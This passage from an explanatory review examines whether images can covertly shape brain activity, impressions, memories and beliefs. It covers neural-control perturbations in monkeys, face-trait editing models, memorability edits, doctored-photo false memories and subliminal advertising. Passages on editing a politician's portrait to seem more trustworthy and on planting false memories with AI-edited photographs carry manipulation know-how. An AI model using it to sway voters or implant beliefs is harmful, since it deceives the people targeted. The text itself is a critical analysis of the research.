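For patterns across ten sites, the average intended effect was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect. This ratio makes the control look more precise than it was, because the formula divides the side effect by $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Without that division, the unwanted change across the other directions was slightly larger than the intended one. The unwanted change varied between photographs, so averaging over several cancelled some of it and raised the ratio to 4.9. The same cancellation might also occur in brain areas that combine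 activity over a second or two.

The choice of patterns probably also inflated the average. In three of the four experiments included in it, eight of the ten patterns were the ones the model had predicted would be easiest to produce.

The researchers also used the model to search for a single perturbation that would work on any photograph. It predicted that such a perturbation would have no net effect, so the alteration has to depend on what the viewer is looking at. For controlling neural activity in everyday life, Gaziv and colleagues imagine augmented-reality glasses that compute each change fast enough to keep up with the wearer's gaze, but in their own experiments they typically used 5,000 optimisation steps per photograph.

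### Brain scans of people

Studies of healthy people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons, so it can show that a face-selective region is more active but not which of its neurons are firing.

Many of these studies rely on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from eight people who looked at thousands of photographs. Researchers can use it to fit and test a model without scanning anyone themselves, so a claim of "control" may apply to a brain or only to a model.

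*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (2023) reports tests on actual brains. The researchers fitted a model to each of eight people for each of three brain regions and averaged the eight predictions. From 72,000 photographs, they picked the 40 predicted to activate a region most and 40 predicted to produce an average response. They also used the models to help generate artificial images. When they scanned people looking at these pictures, the observed activity matched the targets well. But choosing a photograph because it activates a face region is hardly adversarial, since a photograph of a face would be an obvious choice.

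In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing brain scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset to fit models of regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. They then made nearly two million attacks on those models. Models built on standard networks predicted the recorded responses well, but a perturbation too faint for people to notice could push a prediction far outside the usual range. A perturbation made for one of these models had little effect on the others, so the perturbations probably exploited peculiarities of each model and would do little to a brain.

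Robust models required larger changes to the images, but those changes transferred better and looked meaningful. Raising the face region's predicted response made a picture more face-like, and raising the place region's predicted response turned people into parts of the background. McNeal and Ratan Murty present these pictures as predictions for future experiments.

*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) extends image synthesis to the amygdala, a structure involved in processing emotions. The researchers generated artificial images to strongly activate models of the whole amygdala and its parts. A strong response in one of these models predicts a strong response in the amygdala, but doesn't by itself show that the image would upset or calm anyone.

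| Study | Who saw the new images | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues | Monkeys | Activity of V4 sites |
| Ponce and colleagues | Monkeys | Firing rates, mostly in IT |
| Yuan and colleagues | Monkeys and people | IT activity in monkeys, category reports in people |
| Guo and colleagues | Monkeys | Sensitivity of individual neural sites |
| Gaziv and colleagues (2025) | Monkeys | Activity patterns across IT sites |
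| *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* | People | fMRI activity in three regions |
| *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* | Nobody in a scanner | Predictions of models fitted to existing fMRI |

### From a response to a thought

One of the 2025 experiments shows that a neural pattern can be very different from a thought. Gaziv and colleagues chose the logo of their university, MIT, as a pattern to produce in a monkey's IT cortex. They split it into 11 columns and designed a separate set of altered photographs for each, so that activity across six sites would match that column. When they plotted the average responses side by side, the logo was clearly recognisable. But the monkey had seen the photographs for different columns in separate trials, in random order. The logo appeared only in the researchers' chart, which gives no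 reason to think the monkey had MIT in mind.

Strongly controlling a few sites in IT may not change what the viewer sees. The researchers judged by eye that the altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals, and they suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to a similar percept. They list tests of perception as future work. They recorded about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons, so their claim that the perturbations left other activity unchanged applies only to the neurons they could observe.

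Activity and perception sometimes change together, as with Yuan and colleagues' faces. Even then, activity in a face region, which an ordinary portrait also produces, is evidence that the viewer is looking at something face-like. Researchers can infer little from it about whose face the viewer thinks it is, and less about whether the viewer trusts that person.

A belief would be much harder to target with this method. To fit a model in the second step, researchers need recordings in which the response they want to control varies from image to image. This is easy for a face-selective neuron, because some pictures excite it more than others. For the belief that a particular bank will fail, they would need a measurable pattern of activity that distinguishes believers from everyone else, and a collection of unrelated pictures that already produce that pattern to different degrees. None of these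 studies included either. Optimisation can push a response beyond the range in the recordings, as it did in V4, but only when there is already some relation between pixels and response.

The best case for a wider effect comes from anatomy. IT connects directly to the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, and Gaziv and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that a barely visible perturbation might strongly change activity there without disturbing ordinary vision. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019), Bashivan similarly said that a good model of the neurons involved in emotions or in certain disorders might let researchers drive those neurons to help patients. If that worked, a picture might lift someone's mood or make them uneasy. Making someone uneasy with a picture of a lake would still be very different from giving them a belief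 about a bank, although the unease might influence a judgement they were already making.

### Access to the viewer's brain

The most precise results required surgery to implant electrodes. Gaziv and colleagues put two or three arrays of 96 electrodes in each monkey, and a single day of fitting took more than 20,000 image presentations. The finished model applied only to the few sites they had recorded in that animal. They suspect the real effects were less precise than the model predicted partly because individual brains differ. Better data might not close the gap. When they replaced the monkey with a simulated one built from their own network, precision still fell to a fifth of the predicted value, even when they fitted the model with about as many images as ImageNet contains.

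Ponce and colleagues suggest that fMRI might replace electrodes in guiding live evolution, because their method also worked with the average activity of up to 32 sites. This would be slow because the blood-oxygen signal takes several seconds to rise and fall. At four seconds per picture, a search with 10,000 presentations would take about 11 hours in the scanner.

Image makers don't need to record from the viewer's brain if they accept a coarser target. Yuan and colleagues based their neuron model on one monkey, yet its pictures could affect human observers, and the averaged fMRI model worked on people outside the original dataset. These methods rely on features that most brains share, such as a region that prefers faces. They cannot target anything that differs from one viewer to the next, which includes most of a person's beliefs.

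## Images that change impressions, memories and beliefs

The perturbation experiments measured what people reported seeing, and the brain recordings measured neural activity, but neither measured trust or belief. Two Google teams (Elsayed and colleagues, and Veerabadran and colleagues) asked whether subtle changes to a politician's photograph could make him look more or less trustworthy, but neither team tested it. Their networks had learned to name animals and objects, whereas this kind of attack needs a model that can rate how trustworthy a face looks.

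With such a model, researchers could make perturbations in much the same way, except that each step would raise the face's predicted trustworthiness instead of the probability of "cat". They could then show people two versions of one portrait, each altered by at most a few levels, and ask in which one the man looks more trustworthy. To test for a political effect, they would also have to show each version to a separate group and ask how people would vote.

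Psychologists now have models that predict how trustworthy people will find a face, and have used these models to redraw faces. Redrawing allows much larger changes than a faint perturbation does.

### Making a face look more trustworthy

In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) studied the impressions people form of strangers from their faces alone. They generated just over 1,000 realistic faces by computer and asked people online to rate them on 34 attributes, including age, hair colour, trustworthiness and electability. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, which produced 1,020,000 ratings.

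The generator that made the faces turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture. For each attribute, the researchers looked for a set of weights that would predict a face's average rating from its list:

$$y = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_{512}\, z_{512}$$

Here $y$ is the average rating, the $z$ values are the numbers the generator uses to draw the face, and the $w$ values are the weights. To make a face look more trustworthy, the researchers add a multiple of the trustworthiness weights to its numbers, giving $z + \beta w$, and the generator redraws it. A larger $\beta$ changes the face more, and a negative one makes it look less trustworthy. The team has patented the method, which *Data-driven, photorealistic social face-trait encoding, prediction, and manipulation using deep neural networks* (2022) compares to moving a slider.

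For most attributes, the model explained between half and almost four-fifths of the variation in average ratings of faces it hadn't been trained on. No model could have explained all of it, because the raters partly disagreed with one another. These figures measure how well the model predicts impressions of a face, not how much an edited portrait would influence voters.

The model also needed a lot of data. For nearly every attribute, its predictions kept improving as the researchers added faces, up to 1,000. An attacker who wanted to model a different audience's impressions might need about 30,000 ratings for each attribute.

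Changing only one impression is also hard. If $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weights for two attributes, moving a face by $\beta w_k$ changes its predicted rating on the other attribute by $\beta\, w_j \cdot w_k$. In the ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected, trustworthiness and dominance had a correlation of −0.81, so about two-thirds of the variation in one could be predicted from the other. If someone edited a politician's portrait to make him look more trustworthy, he would probably also look less dominant, which might lose him some of the votes he gained. Earlier research had found a much weaker correlation, around −0.2, so the size of this side effect may depend on which faces people rate. Trustworthiness had almost no correlation with looking smart (0.02).

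The formula has no equivalent of the limit $\epsilon$. The generator redraws the whole face, and the features that make it look trustworthy are visible. Peterson and colleagues give large eyes and upturned lips as examples. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* reports that the participants, who were mostly white, found faces with bigger smiles and whiter complexions more familiar. A viewer may not realise that someone has edited the portrait, but can see that the man is smiling. Choosing among unedited photographs can have the same effect. Uddenberg suggests that a wedding photographer with 100 pictures of a couple could use the model to pick those that give the right impression, and a campaign manager could do the same.

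A fainter version might still work. According to *The Expressive Triad*, people judge neutral faces partly by their slight resemblance to emotional expressions, and the shape, colour and texture of the face all contribute. Someone could therefore edit a politician's neutral face to look slightly more like a smile while still appearing neutral. This seems more promising than grain designed on an object classifier because it uses a cue people already respond to. Researchers would still need to measure how small the change could be before the effect disappeared.

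Even a successful edit wouldn't affect everyone alike. Peterson and colleagues' model predicts the average impression of at least 30 raters, so it captures only the part of an impression that people share. Its raters were also mostly white North Americans. *Face evaluation* (2025), a review, says that a 2008 account didn't foresee how important differences between viewers would be. Peterson and colleagues make a related point about familiarity, which probably depends on whom each viewer knows.

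Impressions of faces, like implanted thoughts, come without reasons. People form them quickly, and Peterson and colleagues note that judgements of qualities such as trustworthiness are generally inaccurate, yet affect outcomes ranging from election results to prison sentences. A voter may, for example, decide that a candidate is honest from the shape of his mouth. However, an image maker can use this only for qualities that people already read into faces, such as honesty, and not for something like a candidate's opposition to a new railway line.

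### Making a picture easier to remember

Researchers have also used models to change how well people remember a picture. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, combined BigGAN with MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable an image is. They looked for a single direction $\theta$ in the generator's list of numbers that would raise the predicted score of any picture by a chosen amount $\alpha$. They found it by minimising

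$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A(G(z + \alpha\theta)) - (A(G(z)) + \alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from the list $z$, and $A$ is MemNet's score for it. The expression is zero if every picture's score changes by exactly $\alpha$.

The researchers then tested whether people remembered the altered pictures better. They made five versions of each of 1,500 pictures, with $\alpha$ running from −0.2 to 0.2. Online participants watched a stream of images, each shown for 600 milliseconds, and pressed a key when they recognised one from earlier in the stream. Each test picture reappeared after 34 to 139 others, about 50 seconds to a little over three minutes later. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

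People recognised more of the pictures with every step up in $\alpha$. In the researchers' regression, the log odds of recognising a picture rose by 1.92 per unit of $\alpha$. If people recognised an original picture half the time, they would therefore recognise its most memorable version about 59% of the time and its least memorable version about 41% of the time.

The changes were easy to see. The more memorable versions tended to show a larger, more central object in brighter colours against a simpler background. A cheeseburger became rounder and brighter, and dogs sometimes gained more expressive eyes. Enlarging the object alone helped much less. In a separate experiment, going from the smallest object to the largest raised the log odds by about 0.18, compared with 0.77 for the full range of memorability edits.

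These changes didn't make the pictures look more fake. When Goetschalckx and colleagues showed viewers a generated picture beside a real photograph for 1.6 seconds and asked which was which, the value of $\alpha$ didn't significantly affect their answers. As with the edited faces, a viewer sees the change as part of the picture's content and doesn't know that the picture ever looked different. The method couldn't yet edit ordinary photographs, only pictures that the generator had made.

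The same team trained the system to make pictures more attractive or more emotionally positive. A teddy bear seemed to smile more, and skies turned bluer. For these qualities, they checked that the predicted scores went up but didn't ask people whether they liked the pictures more or felt better. They did find that people remembered the more attractive pictures slightly more often.

*CogBlender* (2026) applies this kind of control to newer systems that generate pictures from a written description. It can adjust a picture's memorability and three dimensions of emotion: how pleasant the picture feels, how intense the feeling is, and how much in control the viewer feels. The researchers say they could easily add other qualities. As with the brain recordings, though, a model can learn only qualities that ordinary pictures vary in, so it couldn't learn this way to make viewers believe that a particular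 bank will fail.

### A balloon ride that never happened

A doctored photograph can convey a far more specific idea. In 2002, the psychologists Kimberley Wade and Maryanne Garry, with two colleagues, used one to try to give adults a false memory of a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon. According to *Photoshop Your Past*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, half the participants "remembered" the ride, often in rich detail. The full results are less dramatic, but still striking.

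The 20 participants were students aged 18 to 28. For each participant, a relative working with the researchers confirmed that the participant had never been in a balloon and supplied photographs of them between the ages of four and eight. The researchers chose three photographs of real events, such as birthday parties, and made a fourth by pasting the child and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon.

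An interviewer met each participant three times over one to two weeks and asked for everything they could remember about each picture. If they remembered nothing, she reassured them that many people can't recall childhood events at first. She then asked them to close their eyes and imagine being back in the balloon, including the weather, who was with them and the view over the side of the basket. After the first interview, participants took copies of the pictures home and were told to spend a few minutes each night trying to recover the missing memories.

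Five people then sorted the participants' accounts into four groups. An account was a clear false memory if the participant claimed to remember the ride and added details that weren't in the picture. It was a partial false memory if the participant added details, such as feelings or who was there, but didn't claim to remember the ride. Others described images of a ride without presenting them as memories, and the rest remembered nothing.

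| Account of the balloon ride | After the first interview | After the third interview |
|---|---|---|
| Clear false memory | 1 | 4 |
| Partial false memory | 6 | 6 |
| Images, but not claimed as memories | 3 | 5 |
| No memory | 10 | 5 |

The 50% in the summary is the sum of the first two rows after the third interview. Clear memories alone made up 20%, up from 5% after the first interview. With so few participants, all these percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 27% to 73% for the combined figure and about 6% to 44% for clear memories.

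Participants' confidence ratings support the stricter count. Those with clear false memories were on average 67% confident that the ride had happened. Those with partial memories were only 25% confident, so most of them probably thought it hadn't. Participants averaged 91% confidence in the real events they remembered. About a fifth of the participants therefore formed something like a belief in the ride, and a further 30% formed vague impressions that they mostly doubted.

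A correction can remove a false belief but leave the mental picture behind. When the interviewer revealed that one picture was fake, one participant was amazed and admitted having started to believe the ride was real. The participant still felt as if it had happened and could sort of see images of it. Similarly, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

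### How a photograph becomes a memory

Psychologists explain such results through source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a mental image came from. Someone who pictures a beach may be remembering a holiday, a film or a daydream, and has to judge which. On this account, a false memory of an event develops in three stages:

1. The person accepts that the event could have happened.
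2. The person builds up a mental image and a story around it.
3. The person mistakes this construction for a memory of a real experience.

A photograph can help create a false memory in three ways. Participants shown a fake photograph of themselves in a hot-air balloon often reasoned that the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it. The photograph also gave them faces, clothes and a basket to start imagining from. An image that comes to mind easily is more likely to feel like a memory, and the balloon ride probably came to mind easily after a week of practice imagining it.

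Participants supplied most of the memory themselves. On average, fewer than 30% of the clauses in their accounts contained anything visible in the photograph. One participant eventually recalled that the ride had cost about $10, that it must have been a Saturday, and that Mum had stayed on the ground to take the picture. The forgery led them to believe there was something to remember, and they drew the other details from imagination and real events.

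This account also suggests why a hidden perturbation would be unlikely to have the same effect. The process starts with an event that the viewer judges plausible, and grain in a photograph of a lake doesn't give the viewer an event to consider.

### The effect of interviews and stories

The balloon experiment had no comparison group that was interviewed without the doctored photograph, or that saw the photograph without the imagining exercises, so it can't separate the photograph's effect from the interviewer's. No participant reported a memory on first seeing the photograph, but seven had a clear or partial one by the end of the same interview, after the interviewer had encouraged them to imagine the scene. Some may also have reported memories because she plainly expected them to.

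Results vary widely in experiments that use stories instead of photographs. In the best-known one, researchers told people how they had supposedly got lost in a shopping mall as children. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) puts the share who reported a false memory at 25% in the original experiment and 35% in a recent, larger replication. In similar experiments up to 2002, the share ranged from 0% to 56%, with a weighted average of 30%. The balloon researchers thought the range probably reflected differences in how plausible the event was, how much imagining participants did, and how long the experiment lasted.

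In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, Garry and Wade gave people either a fake photograph or a fake narrative, and the narratives produced more false memories. The balloon photograph's 50% therefore doesn't show that pictures are more powerful than words. The narratives may have worked better because a photograph fixes many details, and the viewer may notice that one of them is wrong. A participant might, for example, recognise the pasted figure from another family photograph. A short story leaves people free to imagine whatever fits their own childhood.

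The Association for Psychological Science reports that undoctored photographs also seem to make false stories more believable and easier to "remember". The photograph strengthens a false belief without depicting it, but the story still has to state that belief in words. An attacker using this effect would not need to perturb an image, since an ordinary family photo might be enough.

Doctored images can affect more than childhood memories. In other experiments, they have changed people's attitudes to branded products, led some people to accept guilt for something they hadn't done, and led others to inform on innocent peers. These effects are more serious than choosing the more cat-like omelette. They also depend on people seeing something relevant in the forgery and believing it is genuine.

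### AI-edited photographs and videos

Planting memories in a large population would be very slow if each person needed three interviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, tested a method that would be much easier to use on many people. They showed people photographs, then versions that AI tools had edited or animated, and then asked about the originals.

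The 200 participants, all in the United States, looked through 24 photographs in two minutes and then played Pac-Man for another two. Each of four groups then saw a different second set. One group saw the original photographs again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had edited 12 of the 24, with changes such as adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice and changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos made from either the original or the edited photographs.

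Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether it had shown a military presence. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted any wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

| What participants saw second | False memories | Correct answers | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
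|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

The control group's 18.9% shows how often people simply forget or guess wrong. The correction for guessing from the earlier experiments can allow for this if the control rate takes the place of chance:

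$$p + (1-p) \times 0.189 = 0.314 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.15$$

So the edited photographs determined about 15% of the answers, and by the same calculation the videos made from them determined 24%. Both figures are several times the 4% for the faintest perturbations in the experiments with pairs of pictures, although the tasks are very different. In still pictures, edits to people raised the rate of false memories from 19% to 42%, while edits to objects raised it only from 16% to 21%.

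Many participants probably each took in one or two of the edits, rather than a few highly suggestible people accepting most of them. These figures are shares of answers, so they don't distinguish between the two, but the spread of people's scores helps. If 15% of participants had accepted every edit and the others none, the standard deviation would have been about 30 percentage points. It was 16. Older participants had slightly fewer false memories, about one fewer for every 30 years of age, and distrust of the media made no significant difference.

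Even 15% may be too high, because the control group saw the original photographs twice, while the other group saw the originals of the edited pictures only once. The second look may have refreshed the control group's memories, which would account for some of the gap. A fairer comparison would include people who saw the originals once and then looked at something unrelated.

It's also unclear how much the videos added. People who saw videos of the edited photographs gave fewer correct answers than those who saw the photographs themselves, but the researchers report no significant difference in false memories between the two groups.

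A wrong answer in this test is weaker evidence of a false memory than a reported memory of a balloon ride. Participants had about five seconds for each photograph. Someone who couldn't remember whether there had been a military vehicle in the street could sensibly rely on the version they had seen more recently, even without feeling that they remembered a vehicle. The higher confidence among those who saw edited photographs suggests that some did more than guess. But the test came straight after the second set of pictures, so it can't show whether the false memories lasted until the next day.

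The researchers told every participant that the second set consisted of "filtered" versions, and they labelled its pictures as AI-enhanced. False memories were common anyway, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues take as evidence that passive labels may not be enough. This conclusion is reasonable, although without an unlabelled group they couldn't tell whether the label had reduced the effect. The label was also vague, since "AI-enhanced" might mean better colours, and the researchers didn't tell participants which details had changed. Warning them that someone had added a military vehicle would be a much harder test of whether false memories persist despite a label.

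The experiment didn't try to change anyone's political opinions. The researchers avoided pictures that might damage reputations or promote extremism, and they chose politicians from countries with little influence on American politics. A viewer who wrongly remembers soldiers at a protest might think differently about the protest, but that effect would have to be measured separately.

### What open depiction makes possible

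Of the experiments described so far, those with doctored photographs come closest to producing a lasting belief in a substantial share of viewers. The balloon memories developed over one to two weeks, whereas the perturbation experiments recorded answers within moments of seeing a picture. The memories were also more specific, because a family balloon ride is one of countless events a person could remember, whereas participants who chose "cat" in the perturbation experiments had only two buttons to choose from.

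Longer viewing can also strengthen the influence of a doctored photograph, whereas it removed most of the influence of the perturbations in the 2018 experiment. The balloon participants had the photograph in front of them while they talked about it, and then took a copy home to study. Looking at a forgery more closely protects viewers only if it reveals a flaw or a contradiction. Otherwise, it gives them more detail to use in imagining the event.

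A forged image is also easier to correct because it shows its false content openly. A participant can ask a parent whether the balloon ride took place, and a newspaper can publish the original photograph, which has no soldiers in it.

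## Subliminal messages, flashing images and mass audiences

Long before adversarial images existed, people claimed that subliminal images, which appear too briefly or too faintly for viewers to report having seen them, could influence thousands of strangers at once. Unlike the balloon photographs, these images supposedly worked without an interviewer's help. The most famous claim concerns a cinema in New Jersey.

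### James Vicary's cinema test

On 12 September 1957, a market researcher named James Vicary held a press conference in New York. He said he had installed a tachistoscope, which projects images for a tiny fraction of a second, in a cinema in Fort Lee. Messaris (2013) describes the supposed test in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*. Every five seconds during the film, the device flashed "eat popcorn" or "drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3000 of a second. Vicary said that 45,699 people attended over six weeks, and that Coca-Cola sales rose by 18.1% and popcorn sales by 57.5%.

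Accounts of the test don't quite agree. The Wall Street Journal's report, quoted by Fairleigh Dickinson University, put the rise in popcorn sales at 57.7%. In Messaris's version the two messages alternated throughout each film, but Rogers (1992) describes a news release in which they ran on alternate nights. Alternating by night would have allowed a fair test, because Vicary could have compared popcorn sales on popcorn nights with those on Coca-Cola nights, but he never published such a comparison.

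Even if the sales figures were genuine, they also wouldn't show how many viewers the messages affected. If 20 in every 100 people normally bought popcorn, a rise of 57.5% would mean 31 or 32 buyers, so the messages would have influenced about 12 people in 100. Hot weather or a popular film could also raise sales above the cinema's usual level.

Advertisers, regulators and psychologists asked Vicary for proof. *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) describes the demonstrations and tests that followed. Vicary's machine sometimes failed, and when it worked the audience felt little urge to obey. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation pressed him for his data and a full description of his procedure, and he produced neither. Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged him to repeat the test under controlled conditions, with an independent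 firm supervising. In the repeat test, sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn didn't change.

In 1958, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran its own test, flashing "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme. Telephone use didn't rise, and nobody called the station. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, nearly 500 wrote in and none got it right. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the show, apparently because they assumed the message was about food or drink.

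Vicary gave up the claim in a 1962 interview with Advertising Age. Pratkanis says Vicary admitted to a fabrication, but the words Pratkanis quotes are a little milder. Vicary said that his company had done no research beyond what a patent application required, and that he had only "a small amount of data-too small to be meaningful". Nobody has ever seen evidence that the messages sold anything.

### How the story shaped public belief

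Vicary's confession came too late to undo the publicity, and Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* notes that it got far less attention than his original announcement. In 1957 the magazine The Nation had called subliminal advertising the most alarming invention since the Gatling gun. The National Association of Broadcasters forbade its members to use it, and Britain and Australia banned it.

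Pratkanis cites polls that trace the spread of the idea. Nine months after the story broke, 41% of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. By the early 1980s the figure was 81%, and more than 68% of those people, or about 55% of everyone surveyed, thought it helped to sell products. *Who does Red Bull give wings to*, a 2015 study of subliminal advertising, cites a survey in which 62% of American adults believed subliminal messages were constantly bombarding them.

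In the 1970s the author Wilson Bryan Key extended the idea from flashed words to ordinary pictures, which brings it closer to adversarial images. He claimed that advertisers hid sexual messages in photographs. His best-known example was a gin advertisement in which, he said, reflections in the ice cubes spelled "sex". Key reported that 62% of more than a thousand people who saw the advertisement felt "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". As Pratkanis points out, Key had no control group. He didn't show other people the same picture without the letters, so he couldn't know whether the letters made any difference.

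People can also feel an effect just because they expect one. Pratkanis and two colleagues gave volunteers audio tapes that supposedly contained subliminal messages to improve either memory or self-esteem, and secretly swapped the labels on half of them. After five weeks of daily listening, neither memory nor self-esteem had improved. But people who thought they had the memory tape tended to believe that their memory was better, whichever tape they had heard, so this false belief came from the label, which they could read.

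### Thirsty people and iced tea

Psychologists distinguish subliminal perception from subliminal persuasion. Pratkanis accepts that people can pick up information they don't report seeing, but he found no clear evidence in more than 200 academic papers that such information changes behaviour. An article from the Center for Inquiry (1999) replied that sceptics like him had given readers an incomplete picture, and that subliminal persuasion might be less far-fetched than they supposed.

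Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) tested a more modest version of Vicary's claim in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*. While participants did a visual detection task, the screen flashed "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, 25 times for 23 milliseconds each. For a control group, it flashed the meaningless string "Npeic Tol". Participants then said whether they would choose Lipton Ice or a mineral water. The "Lipton Ice" flashes made people more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers made some participants thirsty with salty sweets, and again the flashes affected only thirsty people.

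The usual explanation is that a thirsty person already wants a drink, and the flash only makes one brand come to mind slightly more easily when it is time to choose. But according to Rogers, Vicary had promised in his news release that an invisible image could make people buy something they didn't want.

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that the effect of subliminal faces, like that of brand names, depended on thirst. After subliminal smiles, thirsty participants poured and drank more of a beverage and were willing to pay more for it. Subliminal frowns had the opposite effect. Participants reported no change in their feelings, so the faces seem to have influenced what they did without producing a mood they noticed.

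A warning can remove the effect. In an experiment with 173 students, reported in The Psychologist, Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed the name of 7-Up or Nestea for 17 milliseconds at everyone except a control group, then offered the students a hypothetical choice between the two drinks. Beforehand, the researchers told half of those shown a brand name that a subliminal message was coming and that such messages can affect behaviour. The warning protected thirsty participants from the effect, although they still couldn't see the brand name.

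The brand effect may not be reliable. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, reports a failed replication from 2024. The first experiment, with 230 participants, produced some hints of an effect. The second, with 146 thirsty participants, showed no effect.

That result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If the 146 people were in two equal groups and chose between two drinks, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 23 percentage points. It would usually not have detected a much smaller difference.

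Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, suggest that any effect on consumer choice is indeed much smaller. *Who does Red Bull give wings to* cites an estimate of about $r = 0.06$, where $r$ is the correlation between receiving the message and making the intended choice. With two equal groups choosing between two equally popular options, the expected shares are

$$0.5 + \frac{r}{2} = 0.53 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 - \frac{r}{2} = 0.47$$

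so 53% of people who got the message and 47% of those who didn't would choose the advertised product. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2,200 participants, many times more than most of these experiments had.

Other meta-analyses report larger effect sizes for other kinds of priming. They often use Cohen's $d$, the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation. An $r$ of 0.06 is equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.12.

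*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten et al., 2016) pooled 133 studies that showed people words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect on behavior of about $d$ = 0.33. The effect was larger when people valued the goal, which fits the results with thirst. But many of the words were visible, so the figure isn't an estimate for subliminal messages alone.

Van den Bussche and colleagues (2009), in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, found a $d$ of about 0.8 when people sorted words or pictures into categories just after a subliminal prime. These tasks typically measure how quickly people press a key. A prime that reliably speeds the response by a few hundredths of a second can produce a large $d$ without changing anyone's answer, let alone what they buy or believe.

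Messaris also asks whether a hidden message works better than the same message shown openly, which is the question that matters most to an advertiser. He found no experiments on subliminal advertising that tested this, because they compared a hidden message with no message. Studies of product placement have made the comparison, and in the most direct of them, an obvious placement was more memorable than a subtle one and did not make the product less appealing.

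### How researchers check what people saw

All of these results depend on participants not consciously seeing the message. Researchers usually flash a word or picture for a few hundredths of a second, then cover it with a mask, such as a random pattern or a row of symbols. Without a mask, even a very brief image can be easy to see. Elsayed and colleagues also masked their adversarial photographs, but participants saw and named them, so the photographs weren't subliminal.

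The simplest way to check whether a flash was subliminal is to ask people if they saw anything. But someone who says no may have glimpsed something and been too unsure to mention it, or may have forgotten it by the end of the session. A stricter check is to show the flashes again and have people choose, for example, whether each one was a brand name or a meaningless string. If they do no better than guessing, the flash was below what psychologists call the objective threshold. The subjective threshold is the point at which people say they saw nothing, and it usually allows longer or clearer images.

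Even a forced-choice check is weak if it is short. Suppose that a participant clearly sees the word on 30% of trials and guesses on the rest. The expected share of correct answers is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

or 13 out of 20. But with only 20 trials, someone has to get at least 15 right before the researchers can confidently rule out guessing. This participant would do that only about a quarter of the time. Three times out of four, the researchers would record as "unaware" a person who read the word on nearly a third of the trials.

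If those trials produce an effect, it seems to be subliminal influence but may be the ordinary influence of a word that people read. Removing everyone who scores above chance doesn't fully solve the problem. As Shanks (2017) explains in *Regressive Research*, some people score at chance on a noisy test because they were unlucky, so the remaining group will include people who saw more than their scores suggest.

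Psychologists met this difficulty long ago. Pratkanis describes a dispute that began in 1900, when a researcher named Dunlap claimed that shadows too faint to see could produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two other teams couldn't replicate it. Three decades later, Joseph Bressler found that the illusion became more likely as the faint lines came closer to being visible. On some trials, participants may have seen enough of them to influence their judgement.

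Better experiments test awareness many times, in the same people and under the same conditions as the main task. Interesting findings can disappear under such strict tests. In *Evidence That Instrumental Conditioning Requires Conscious Awareness in Humans*, Skora and colleagues (2021) revisited reports that people can learn from subliminal symbols which choices will win them money. When the researchers checked more carefully that participants hadn't seen the symbols, they found no such learning.

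Vicary's technique would have been hard to use on television in any case. Messaris notes that a frame lasts 1/24 of a second in an ordinary film and 1/30 of a second on American television. When he inserted Vicary's slogans into a film clip for one frame at a time, the flashes were easy to notice even when too quick to read. Phones and computer monitors can now show much shorter flashes (a 120 Hz screen can change its picture every 8 milliseconds), but the message would still need a mask, which viewers might well notice.

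### How long the effect lasts

To sell popcorn, a subliminal message in a cinema must also have an effect that lasts until viewers reach the counter. Ruch, Züst and Henke (2016), in *Subliminal messages exert long-term effects on decision making*, note that subliminal effects typically decay within a second. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, found effects that lasted longer than five seconds, but they used highly familiar logos such as McDonald's, so the flash only had to reactivate an existing memory.

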